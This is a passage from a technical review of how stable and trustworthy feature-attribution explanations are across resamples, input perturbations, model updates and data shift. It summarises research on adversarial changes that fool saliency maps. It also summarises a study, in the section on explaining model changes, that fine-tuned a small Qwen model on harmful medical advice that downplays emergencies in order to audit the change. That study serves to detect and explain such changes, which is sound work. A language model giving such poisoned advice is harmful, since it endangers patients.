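All these decisions depend on conventional thresholds, such as a 10% flip rate or a 5% significance level. If a feature enters the top ten in 80 of 100 resamples, the standard error of that 80% estimate is four percentage points. An 80% cutoff would therefore treat two similar features differently partly by chance. More resamples would reduce that error but would not justify choosing 80% over 70%.

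### What resampling can miss

Correlated features can make useful information look unreliable. Suppose a feature's total SHAP score has a median of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, which gives a RoSHAP score of 100. If the dataset contains two near-copies of this feature and each refit uses only one, each copy's total is zero half the time and about 10 otherwise. Each copy then has a standard deviation of about 5 and a RoSHAP score of about 10. Both copies drop in the ranking even though every model relies on one of them.

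Resampling also cannot reveal a bias that all the fits share. Agarwal and colleagues simulated datasets with 250 rows and 100 features. Half of the features were correlated with each other, and six of those affected the outcome. When the signal was weak and the correlation high, MDI and TreeSHAP ranked the uncorrelated, irrelevant features above the six relevant ones on average over 50 datasets. Correlated features compete for the same splits, which leaves more splits for the irrelevant features. Those splits fit noise, and measuring importance on the training rows counts that fit as importance. Bootstrapping such a dataset would tend to reproduce the error.

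Comparing several importance measures can expose some of these biases. Man and Chan (2020), in *The best way to select features?*, averaged many runs of permutation importance, LIME and SHAP on random forests. The selected features varied less with more runs, but the three methods did not necessarily select the same ones. All three sets improved predictions on new data by similar amounts, so predictive performance gave no basis for choosing among them.

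## Small changes to the input

A model's gradient can differ sharply between two nearby inputs that give the same output. The function $f(x) = |x|$ outputs 0.01 at both $x = -0.01$ and $x = 0.01$, but its gradient is −1 at the first point and 1 at the second. The gradient changes by 2, which is 100 times the 0.02 change in the input.

Most image classifiers contain many such kinks because they are built from ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. The function $|x|$ is itself the sum of two ReLUs, $\mathrm{relu}(x) + \mathrm{relu}(-x)$. Integrated gradients is steadier in this example. With a baseline of 0, completeness requires its score to equal the change in output from the baseline, which is 0.01 at both points. But with many features, completeness fixes only the sum of their scores.

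### Altered photographs

In 2017 Ghorbani and colleagues tested 512 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, that the network SqueezeNet had classified correctly. They explained each classification with plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares the network's internal activity on the photograph with its activity on a reference image. Then they changed each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255, without changing the predicted label.

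When the changes were random, on average less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000 for all three methods. But the overall shape of the maps barely changed, because most of the reshuffling was among nearby pixels. By comparison, two unrelated maps would share only about 2% of their top 1,000, since the images have about 50,000 pixels.

Changes chosen to have the greatest effect disrupted the saliency maps far more. In one example, the map's focus moved from a truck to a cloud above it, while the network still labelled the image "trailer truck". Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disrupt.

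Chosen changes do more than random ones because their effects add up. Ghorbani and colleagues illustrate this with a one-unit model, $S = g(w \cdot x)$. If the pixels change by $\delta$, each pixel's importance changes by a proportion of roughly

$$\frac{g''(w\cdot x)}{g'(w\cdot x)}\,(w\cdot\delta)$$

Suppose $w$ has length 1 and its $d$ weights are equal in size. If each pixel changes randomly by $\varepsilon$, the effects mostly cancel, and $w \cdot \delta$ is typically about $\varepsilon$. If every change pushes $w \cdot \delta$ in the same direction, it is $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, which is over 200 times as large for 50,000 pixels. This fits their other result that maps were harder to change for the much smaller CIFAR-10 images. But the one-unit model cannot explain changes in ranking, because every pixel's score changes by the same proportion. The ranking can change only if the network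 has several units that respond to different pixels.

### Random noise and the worst case

Tests with random noise estimate how often ordinary disturbances change an explanation. If 300 random variations of an image all give nearly the same map, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such variations would change it noticeably. A bank could use such a test to check whether rounding incomes affects the reasons it gives for its decisions. The test offers little protection against someone who deliberately chooses the change, because the most harmful changes may be too rare for random sampling to find.

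A worst-case search can disprove a claim that an explanation is stable under every small change by finding one counterexample, but it doesn't show how often such a change would occur by accident. Such searches matter when someone has a motive to tamper with the input, for example by perturbing a radiograph.

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) reports stability under random and worst-case changes separately, because no finite random sample can cover every direction in a high-dimensional space. On ImageNet, its explainer did about 90 times better than the next-best method in the worst-case tests. Those tests search for the most harmful change and can miss it, so only a mathematical bound can rule out a worse one.

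### Two measures of sensitivity

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed a local version of the Lipschitz constant. For an attribution $\phi$, it is the largest change in the attribution relative to the change in the input, within a small distance $\epsilon$:

$$\hat L(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} \frac{\|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|}{\|x'-x\|}$$

They used it to test LIME and SHAP on random forests trained on standard tabular datasets, and seven explainers on a network that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST. Small changes to the input significantly changed the explanations from all seven, and LIME's changed most. They also found two almost identical photographs of a dog that a larger network classified as a bull mastiff with probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, but the saliency maps looked completely different.

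Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concluded that explainers that query the model with variations of the input, such as LIME, are less stable than those that use gradients. For LIME, some of the measured instability may come from its random sampling. Their formula divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input. If two LIME runs on the same input differ by 0.05, comparing inputs 0.01 apart could give a ratio of 5 even if the change in input had no effect. They did not report how much LIME's explanations vary between runs on the same input. The formula also doesn't require the prediction to stay the same, so a high ratio may reflect a change in the model's output, especially for a random forest, whose output changes in jumps.

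For $|x|$, the ratio has no upper limit. It is 100 between −0.01 and 0.01, and 1,000 between −0.001 and 0.001. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, avoid this problem by not dividing by the distance. Their measure, max-sensitivity, is the largest change in the attribution within a radius $r$:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\|\le r} \|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|$$

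For the gradient of $|x|$, it is 2 whenever the kink lies within the radius, and 0 otherwise. Max-sensitivity has since become a standard measure. These are some of the original results, where lower is more stable:

| Explainer | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.56 | 1.15 | 1.16 |
| Same, with SmoothGrad | 0.28 | 1.15 | 0.59 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.47 | 1.08 | 0.93 |
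| Same, with SmoothGrad | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.35 | 0.93 | not tested |

Smoothing roughly halved the sensitivity on MNIST and ImageNet but helped little on CIFAR-10. Yeh and colleagues estimated the maximum sensitivity by random sampling, so the true values could be higher.

### The same image in different units

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, changed how images were stored without changing the pictures. One network read MNIST digits with black stored as 0 and white as 1. A second network with the same weights read the same digits with black as −1 and white as 0. The researchers adjusted the constants in its first layer to cancel the shift, so both networks gave identical outputs for every picture, with 98.3% accuracy.

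A one-pixel example shows how the explanations can still differ. Let the first model be $2x$ and the second $2x' + 2$, where $x' = x - 1$. For a white pixel, both models output 2.

| Explainer | First model ($x = 1$) | Second model ($x' = 0$) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zero | 2 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 2 | 2 |

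The experiment showed the same pattern. Plain gradients did not change, while gradient times input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline did. SmoothGrad changed only when the method it averaged did. Integrated gradients with a black baseline was unaffected by the uniform shift, but its explanations changed when Kindermans and colleagues added a checkered pattern to every image and adjusted the network to cancel it.

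The network in this experiment computes the same thing in both cases. The explanations differ because zero means black in one encoding and white in the other, so they compare the digit with different pictures. The same can happen with tabular data. If a bank starts recording income as the difference from the average, a baseline of zero means average income instead of no income. A baseline should therefore be defined by what it represents and converted along with the data.

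### Curvature

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, slightly altered photographs so that their explanation maps closely resembled those of unrelated pictures. For example, a dog's map came to look like a cat's. They tested six explanation methods on 100 images each. The classification never changed, and the network's output typically moved by only about 0.001. Three other network designs gave comparable results.

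They explain geometrically why this is possible. The inputs that share one output value form a surface, like a contour line on a hiking map, and the gradient points straight uphill, at right angles to that surface. Moving along the surface keeps the output the same, but the gradient changes direction as the surface bends.

Suppose the contour is a circle of radius 1. A step of 0.01 along it turns the gradient by about half a degree. If the radius is 0.01, the same step turns the gradient by 57 degrees. The output stays constant in both cases. Curvature is 1 divided by the radius, so tighter bends have higher curvature.

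Dombrowski and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let $n$ be the gradient scaled to length 1, and let $d(p,q)$ be the distance between two inputs measured along the surface. Then

$$\|n(p)-n(q)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\,d(p,q) \le \beta C\,d(p,q)$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature nearby and $C$ depends on the network's weights. The number $\beta$ describes how sharply the network's units bend. The theorem covers softplus units, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1+e^{\beta x})$, which are rounded versions of the ReLU. As $\beta$ grows, they approach the ReLU and the bound grows without limit.

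Replacing the two ReLUs in $|x|$ with softplus units of sharpness $\beta$ changes its gradient to $\tanh(\beta x/2)$. Between $x = -0.01$ and $x = 0.01$, this gradient goes from almost −1 to almost 1 when $\beta = 1000$, but only from −0.005 to 0.005 when $\beta = 1$. Explaining a smoothed copy of the network therefore gives steadier maps, but they describe a slightly different function.

The theorem gives an upper limit on how far a gradient map can move, but the map may move less. It assumes that the gradient never gets too close to zero. It covers only one of the six explainers, although the experiments suggest that curvature matters for the others too.

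Training barely constrains some of these gradients. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves that a function's slopes in directions leading away from the data can take any value without changing its outputs on the data. For example, if features $a$ and $b$ are equal in every training row, the models $a$ and $100a - 99b$ make identical predictions on those rows, but their gradients are $(1, 0)$ and $(100, -99)$.

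### Models trained to resist small changes

Adversarial training teaches a network to predict correctly even when someone has slightly altered the input to cause an error. Networks trained this way tend to have cleaner saliency maps.

*On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (Etmann, Lunz and colleagues, 2019) starts with a linear classifier that decides by the sign of $w \cdot x$. To change its decision, the input must move by at least $|w\cdot x|/\|w\|$. For an image of a given size, this distance is greatest when the gradient $w$, which is the saliency map, points in the same direction as the image, so the map looks like the image. For $x = (3,4)$, the distance is 5 if $w = (3,4)$ but 3 if $w = (1,0)$.

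Deep networks followed the same pattern on average. Etmann and colleagues retrained an ImageNet classifier with different penalties on the size of its gradients, and the maps from the more robust versions resembled the images more closely. On MNIST the resemblance increased and then levelled off. However, a map can resemble the image without being faithful, as with the edge detector.

Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2020) found that the reverse also holds in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*. They trained networks to match the clear maps of models that were already robust, and this made the new networks harder to fool.

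Adversarial training also concentrates the maps on fewer pixels. If each pixel can change by up to $\varepsilon$, a linear model's output can change by up to $\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$. Training the model to resist such changes therefore keeps the sum of the absolute weights small, as lasso does. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for two-layer networks, in the limit of large networks, large datasets and small input changes. If adversarial training also chooses arbitrarily among correlated features, like lasso, a map that resists noise might still change when the network is retrained.

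In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) found that adversarial training made maps more similar under random noise, as measured by SSIM, but reduced accuracy. It also worsened relative output stability, which is the change in the explanation divided by the change in the model's output. The table gives the results for plain gradients. FMNIST contains small pictures of clothing, and ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

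| Dataset | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: adversarial | Relative output stability: ordinary | Relative output stability: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 11.03 | 13.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 2.33 | 2.55 |
| ImageNette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 2.74 | 2.88 |

Relative output stability divides the change in the explanation by the change in the model's output, so higher values are worse. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that explanations can fluctuate even when the output barely changes. However, adversarial training is meant to make the output change less, and a smaller output change raises the ratio even if the explanation changes no more than before.

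SSIM may also have improved partly because the explanations concentrated on fewer pixels, since two blank patches count as identical. Smoothing the network's internal feature maps brought relative output stability closer to that of the ordinary models, but stability remained slightly worse on all three datasets.

### Is the explainer or the model at fault?

Ghorbani and colleagues argue that if the saliency map differs after the image changes, the network is fragile. They say their results do not show that saliency methods are broken, because the gradient is accurate both before and after the change.

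This defence covers only tiny changes to the input, as the function $|x|$ shows. At $x = -0.01$, the gradient of −1 correctly indicates that a tiny increase in $x$ lowers the output. But if $x$ rises by 1, the gradient predicts that the output will fall by 1, when it actually rises by 0.98. Yeh and colleagues prove more generally that if an explanation is much more sensitive to the input than the model's output is, it must predict the effects of larger changes poorly at some nearby input.

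Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Robustness* that most stability tests attribute weaknesses of the network to the explainer. In one of their examples, random noise of at most 0.05 per pixel caused the network to misclassify about half of the altered images, so it was reasonable for the explanations to change. They propose comparing explanations only for inputs that are close together and receive similar scores for the predicted class.

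They tested this on pairs of networks, one well trained and one poorly trained. An older sensitivity measure ranked integrated gradients last among the explainers for the well-trained CIFAR-10 network but fourth for the poorly trained one. Their measure ranked the explainers in the same order for both. This is only weak evidence that the measure isolates the explainer's faults, because an explainer whose output didn't depend on the model would also rank first every time. SmoothGrad ranked second for stability but was the worst at identifying which pixels the network relied on.

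Requiring similar outputs also doesn't show whether the explanation method or the model causes the instability. The function $|x|$ has the same output at −0.01 and 0.01, but its gradient is −1 at the first point and 1 at the second. The new measure would count the gradient as unstable, although it is correct at both points.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that how stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. An engineer looking for faults in a network needs to see how it reacts to background noise, even if those reactions differ between near-identical images. Someone trying to understand what the model is predicting needs the features that matter consistently across similar inputs, so the explanation may have to be more stable than the model itself. A refused applicant is closer to the second case, because advice about savings is useful only if it holds across the amounts the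 applicant could realistically save.

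## New model versions, fine-tuning and shifting data

When a bank replaces its credit model, the reasons it gives for refusals may change as well. *Reasoning Stabilization Point* (2026) measures this kind of explanation drift between successive rounds of training a text model:

$$D = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P}\big(1-\rho(x)\big)$$

Here $P$ is a fixed set of inputs, and $\rho(x)$ is the Spearman correlation between the old and new attributions for input $x$. The drift is 0 if no ranking changes and about 1 if the new rankings are uncorrelated with the old ones.

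The bank can apply the same formula to two versions of its model. But some drift would appear even if the bank only reran the explainer on the old version or retrained that version on the old data, so the drift between versions means little until the bank knows how much drift rerunning and retraining cause on their own.

### Comparing an update with reruns

Suppose the bank trains a model in January and replaces it in July with one trained on newer loans. It explains each model's predictions for the same 500 applications. The numbers below are invented.

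| Comparison | Average drift |
|---|---|
| January model, explainer run twice | 0.03 |
| Two models trained on January's data with different seeds | 0.20 |
| January model and July model | 0.24 |

The drift between versions is eight times the explainer's noise, so the two models differ in how they use the features. An applicant refused in January can't assume the same reasons still apply. However, retraining on January's data alone produces a drift of 0.20, so the bank has little evidence that the newer loans caused the change.

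To test that, the bank could train five models on each dataset and compare the average drift between datasets with the average drift within them. There are 126 ways to divide ten models into two groups of five. If the choice of dataset made no difference, the true division would have a 1 in 126 chance, or 0.8%, of giving the largest gap.

Both versions also need the same background data, because SHAP compares each applicant with it. Suppose each extra $1,000 of savings adds 0.1 to the output of a linear model, and an applicant has $5,000. If savings average $4,000 in the background data, the applicant's savings get a SHAP value of +0.1. If newer background data raise the average to $6,000, the value becomes −0.1, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed.

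### What makes explanations survive a data shift

Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, describe an applicant who is refused because of a low salary and raises their income, only to find that the updated model relies mainly on credit score. To find out which training choices make this less likely, they first derive a limit on how far a network's weights $\theta$ can move when the bank fine-tunes it on shifted data:

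$$\|\theta_2-\theta_1\| \le \sqrt{\frac{L\,d(D_1,D_2)}{\gamma}} + C$$

The distance $d$ is the sum of the differences between each row of the old dataset and its matched row in the new one. $L$ measures how sharply the first model's output changes with its inputs, and $C$ is a small constant. The weight decay $\gamma$ is the size of a ridge penalty on the network's weights. Quadrupling $\gamma$ halves the first term.

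Meyer and colleagues then show that the average change in the gradient is at most the change in the weights multiplied by a factor. For a network with one hidden layer, that factor grows with the size of the weights and the sharpness of the softplus units. The derivation assumes that training finds a unique best solution, which is rarely true of neural networks, so they use it only to predict which choices should help.

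Meyer and colleagues tested the predictions on networks with five layers of 50 units. In one experiment, the networks predicted whether a country's life expectancy was above the global median. They trained the first version on data from before 2012 and the second on data from all years. The table shows the average change in the gradient that they reported.

| Network | Fine-tuned | Retrained from scratch |
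|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no weight decay | 0.201 | 0.295 |
| ReLU, weight decay 0.001 | 0.122 | 0.150 |
| ReLU, weight decay 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| Softplus, sharpness 10 | 0.096 | 0.102 |
| Softplus, sharpness 5 | 0.070 | 0.076 |

The networks had similar accuracy. Some of the improvement from weight decay may come from smaller gradients, because shrinking every gradient to a twentieth of its size would shrink the measured change equally, even if features swapped places in the ranking just as often. But stronger weight decay and smoother units also improved agreement on the top five features in HELOC, a dataset of loan applicants, and that measure doesn't depend on the overall size of the gradients.

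Agreement also depended on the explainer. Meyer and colleagues added modest random noise to the HELOC training data, retrained the model and compared each applicant's top five features before and after. All five features and their signs matched for 1% of applicants with plain gradients, 7% with LIME, 9% with Kernel SHAP and 90% with SmoothGrad. The LIME and Kernel SHAP figures may partly reflect those methods' own sampling noise. Both training runs started from the same random weights, so agreement should be lower if a bank also changes the seed.

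Meyer and colleagues recommend fine-tuning over retraining from scratch, but their evidence for this is weaker. With weight decay of 0.001, fine-tuning moved the weights less than half as far as retraining did (1.53 against 3.50), yet the gradients changed almost as much. With weight decay of 0.01, the gradients changed more after fine-tuning than after retraining. The researchers also trained the first model for longer in the fine-tuning experiments, which makes the two methods harder to compare.

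### Many updates in a row

In an appendix, Caraker and colleagues retrained a model 50 times on simulated data whose features had a correlation of 0.9, adding 5% noise in each round. The Spearman correlation between the current ranking and the first fell to 0.65 by round 10 and 0.18 by round 31, then recovered to 0.42 by round 50. They attribute the recovery to the accumulated noise levelling off, but ordinary variation between retrained models could also explain it.

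The paper reports no comparison with 50 retrainings on unchanged data. At such a high correlation, a new seed alone can reorder the features, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the decline came from the added noise. It does support the paper's advice not to compare rankings from distant versions without checking how stable each one is.

An old explanation can remain useful even if it is no longer the best one. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) used a large set of card transactions whose inputs shifted over time, with no detectable change in how they related to fraud. The model was an isolation forest, which flags transactions that random splits can quickly separate from the rest. Ozechi replaced the original model's five most important features with typical values and measured how much an updated model's score changed.

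The change was 72% to 77% as large as when Ozechi used the updated model's own top five features, and about 14 to 16 times as large as with random features. The shortfall was already present in the first period and did not grow over the next three, which suggests that much of it came from switching to another model rather than from accumulating drift. Training a second forest on the original data would test that explanation, since isolation forests vary with the random seed.

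### Subtracting one version's attributions from another's

Instead of explaining each version separately, an engineer can explain the update itself. Hemmat (2025), in *Delta-Audit*, subtracts each feature's score in version A from its score in version B:

$$\Delta\phi(x) = \phi_B(x) - \phi_A(x)$$

Hemmat applied this to 45 pairings of a dataset with a change to a classical model, such as a random forest. Subtracting one version's scores from the other's removes what they share but combines their random errors. If each score has an independent random error of 0.02, the difference has an error of about 0.028, which could easily hide a small change.

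In February 2026, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues proposed in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* that explanations should focus on the change between two versions of a language model. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on harmful medical advice that played down symptoms and discouraged timely treatment. Before fine-tuning, the model recommended urgent care for 29% of 93 prompts that described emergencies. Afterwards, the rate was 9 to 29 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval).

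For one prompt, integrated gradients scored how much each word contributed to the model's response. In the fine-tuned model alone, "headache" scored highest, but that could have been true before fine-tuning. Subtracting the original model's scores showed that "mild" had gained the most. This fits the change in behaviour, because a model that plays down symptoms might rely more on a word that makes them sound minor.

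"Mild" also gained the most when Ciaperoni and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with other seeds, for a total of three, so the result is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But the three differences are not independent, because each is calculated by subtracting the same original model's scores. If "mild" had an unusually low score in that model, its score would tend to rise each time. The result also comes from a single prompt.

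As a control, the researchers fine-tuned a "placebo" model on correct medical advice with the same settings. Its rate of urgent-care recommendations did not change significantly, so the drop was probably caused by the harmful content rather than by fine-tuning in general. Computing word scores for the placebo model would show whether fine-tuning on correct advice also makes "mild" more important.

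Ciaperoni and colleagues call the differences in attribution correlational, and they also tested for a cause inside the network. As the fine-tuned model wrote its answers, they replaced its internal activity at the third-to-last layer with the original model's. This raised the urgent-care rate by 11.8 points, while doing the same at an early layer had no significant effect. The later layer therefore helps produce the harmful advice, a causal link that subtracting word scores could not establish.

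### Explanation shift as a warning signal

Attributions can also change when the model stays the same but the applicants do not. A bank may want to detect this early, because it can take months to learn who repays. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, turn the change into a warning signal:

1. Compute SHAP scores for held-out rows from the original data and for new rows.
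2. Train a classifier to tell from the scores alone which rows are new.
3. Test the classifier on rows it has not seen.

The reported AUC is the probability that the classifier rates a random new row as more likely to be new than a random old one. A value near 0.5 means the classifier cannot tell new rows from old ones.

They show the advantages over monitoring inputs or outputs with simulated examples:

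| What changes | Each input separately | Model outputs | SHAP scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature the model ignores | Changed | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| The ranges of two features swap | Changed | Unchanged | Changed |
| The correlation between two features rises from 0 to 0.2 | Unchanged | Changed | Changed |

In the second example, the model is $x_1 + x_2$. At first $x_1$ lies between 0 and 1 and $x_2$ between 1 and 2, and then the ranges swap. The score of $x_1$ moves from between −0.5 and 0.5 to between 0.5 and 1.5, but an output monitor would miss this because the outputs have the same distribution before and after. In the third example, a monitor that checks one input at a time would miss the change, though one that checks the inputs jointly could find it.

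SHAP scores add up to the output minus a constant, so the distribution of outputs cannot change unless the distribution of scores does too. With exact scores and enough data, a sufficiently flexible classifier can therefore detect any shift that an output monitor can. Mougan and colleagues used a linear classifier, which mainly detects changes in average scores and can miss a change in their spread.

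In a test on real data, a model trained on 2014 California data to predict long commutes was applied to 2018 data from across the United States. The detector found the smallest shift in California and the largest in Puerto Rico, where citizenship status contributed most to the difference.

The method cannot detect a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome. If a recession makes the same kinds of applicants more likely to default, the model's inputs, outputs and SHAP scores all stay the same while its predictions get worse. Only data on actual repayments would reveal that.

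The same technique can compare groups of people instead of periods. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a classifier trained to predict a protected attribute, such as gender, from SHAP scores. The classifier can find differences that cancel out in the final decisions, for example when a model favours a group on one feature and penalizes it on another.

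### When the ranking stays the same

A monitor that compares only feature rankings can miss a large shift. In the example with $x_1 + x_2$, the average absolute score rises from 0.25 to 1 for both features, so they remain tied.

Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, found similar blind spots with TreeSHAP. When they altered the age and race columns of COMPAS, a random forest's false positive rate rose from 38% to 70% for the protected group and from 10% to 36% for the privileged group. Age was not among the five most important features before or after the change. Attributions describe how the model uses its inputs, so even a more sensitive attribution monitor would need the true outcomes to measure these error rates.

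Zafar and colleagues therefore combine several monitors and call for an audit if any of them detects a change. All 22 of their test settings triggered an alert, including one in which the model's AUC fell only from 87.00% to 86.99%. They acknowledge that the approach risks false alarms and needs more testing on cases where no alert is warranted.

### Commercial monitors and false alarms

Cloud providers sell similar monitors. Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift* uses "skew" for a difference from the training data and "drift" for a change over time in production. Google Cloud says its engineers use attributions as a proxy for model quality when true outcomes arrive late, as in lending and fraud detection. Amazon's service sends an alert when attributions drift past a threshold, according to AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production*. AWS closed the underlying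 product, SageMaker Model Monitor, to new customers on July 30, 2026, but existing customers can still use it.

Amazon's monitor compares overall SHAP values with a baseline using a score called nDCG, as AWS's *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations* describes. Search engineers use nDCG to judge rankings, and it gives the most weight to the top places. In its usual form, with baseline scores $a$ and features in their new order,

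$$\mathrm{nDCG} = \frac{\sum_i a_{\text{new order},i}/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_i a_{\text{old order},i}/\log_2(i+1)}$$

Suppose the baseline scores are 0.30 for savings, 0.28 for duration, 0.10 for history and 0.09 for amount. If savings and duration swap places, nDCG falls only from 1 to 0.99. Reversing the whole order lowers it to 0.75. nDCG therefore avoids alarms over near-ties, but it would barely fall even when such a swap changes the leading feature, which could matter to a refused applicant.

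Drawing new background data for each run can cause false alarms even when neither the model nor the applicants have changed. Suppose a model's output equals a single feature with a standard deviation of 1, and a monitor draws 100 new background rows each time it runs. The averages of two samples typically differ by about 0.14, which shifts every applicant's SHAP value by that amount. An explanation-shift classifier would then reach an AUC of about 0.54. With 10,000 applicants in each group, the AUC would rarely differ from 0.5 by more than 0.01 by chance, so the monitor would report a clear shift. Using the same background rows each time prevents this.

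LIME causes a different problem because it draws new random variations for every applicant. If this noise is equally large in both periods, it gives the classifier nothing extra to detect and mostly hides real shifts. But when a bank compares two explanations of the same applicant, the noise looks like drift. Zafar and colleagues left LIME out of their experiments for this reason. A bank that already uses LIME could instead run it twice on the old version and set the alarm threshold above the difference between the two runs.

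## Tests of whether a stable attribution is correct

Two SHAP runs that give the same reasons for Alice's prediction may both be wrong in the same way. To confirm an attribution, researchers need to know what the model relies on, which they rarely do with real data. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) gives the example of a bird photograph, where an outline of the bird can't serve as the correct answer because the classifier may also use the background. Researchers therefore alter the model or the input in a known way, or train a model to rely on a feature they have planted.

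### Randomizing the model or the labels

For the model-randomization test, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* randomized a network's weights layer by layer, from last to first, and checked after each step how much the saliency map had changed.

The label-randomization test shuffles the training labels, so a picture of a shoe might carry the label "shirt". The researchers trained networks until the networks had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels, though they did no better than chance on new images. If a map looks the same for such a network as for one trained on the correct labels, it cannot explain how images relate to labels.

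Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed these tests, but Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps barely changed when the model's weights were randomized. Guided Backprop computes a gradient but discards negative values at each ReLU, which gives cleaner pictures. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by Grad-CAM's heatmap.

For integrated gradients, the result depended on how similarity was measured. Randomizing the top layers reduced the Spearman correlation between the signed scores before and after to about zero, but the correlation between their absolute values stayed high, and the outline of a bird remained visible.

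The outline remains after randomization because integrated gradients multiplies the gradients by the input. Suppose two pixels have values of 1 and 0.01. Random gradients of 0.5 and −0.8 give scores of 0.5 and −0.008, while gradients of −0.3 and 0.9 give −0.3 and 0.009. The signs flip, but the brighter pixel's score is larger in magnitude both times. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) reports that leaving out the multiplication roughly halved the SSIM between maps before and after randomization. On a text classifier, integrated gradients attributions changed after randomization with or without the multiplication, so failing this test on images does not imply failing it on text.

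The choice of task can also affect the results of these tests. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that the digit is the only object in an MNIST image, so even a random network's map may highlight it. They built images from pairs of photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, where only one determined the label. Guided Backprop highlighted just the espresso for the trained network, but both objects for a random one. Their evidence is a set of example maps, but it shows that Guided Backprop does not always ignore the model.

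*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* adds that randomizing the top layers leaves much of the network intact, so faithful attribution maps from before and after randomization should be somewhat similar. For example, if the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can use it, and both maps should leave the lake blank.

Passing the test is also weak evidence that the highlighted pixels are the right ones, because the test only checks whether the explanation depends on the model. An explainer that used the network's weights to seed random noise would pass easily, since its map would change completely when the weights changed.

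### Deleting the top features

A deletion test removes the highest-scoring features and measures how quickly the model's predictions get worse. If the ranking is faithful, they should get worse faster than when features are removed in random order.

One problem with deletion tests is that they create inputs unlike the model's training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this effect with a network that classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Blanking 90% of the pixels at random cut its accuracy to 0.5%. A network trained on the blanked images reached 63.53%, so most of the drop came from the unfamiliar inputs rather than the lost information.

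ROAR (remove and retrain) blanks the top-ranked pixels in every training and test image, trains new networks on the altered images and measures their accuracy. On this test, plain gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop were no better than a random ranking.

But ROAR evaluates a retrained model rather than the one that produced the explanation, as *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) notes. Suppose a bank's model uses income, and debt ratio carries the same information. If the bank deletes income and retrains, the new model can use debt ratio with no loss of accuracy. Income would then appear unimportant under ROAR, although the original model depended on it.

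The two tests gave very different results in a simulation by Hooker and colleagues, which used 16 features that shared some noise, only four of which carried information about the outcome. Without retraining, deleting the 12 uninformative features first quickly ruined a linear model's accuracy. The researchers count this as an error by the deletion test, but the model may have relied on those features. If $x_1$ is signal plus noise and $x_2$ is the noise alone, the model $x_1 - x_2$ recovers the signal exactly, and deleting $x_2$ puts the noise back. ROAR found no loss until it began deleting the informative features. It measures which features are necessary for predicting the outcome from the data, whereas deletion without retraining measures which features the existing model relies on, though the unnatural inputs it creates distort the result.

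How pixels are deleted also matters. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes several attempts to improve on filling deleted pixels with a fixed value. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a brain-tumour classifier to give consistent heatmaps when an image is flipped or cropped. The share of the heatmap inside the tumour rose from 11% to 18%. Scores improved slightly on a faithfulness test that restores pixels in order of importance, got slightly worse on a deletion test, and did not change on a test that removes whole regions. A heatmap that fits the tumour better therefore does not necessarily explain the classifier better.

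### Planting the answer

Researchers can know the correct attribution in advance if they train a model to use a shortcut. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of children in the youngest age group. To confirm that the resulting model relied on the tag, they added it to other X-rays. This switched the model's prediction to the youngest group for more than 85% of them, compared with less than 10% for a normal model.

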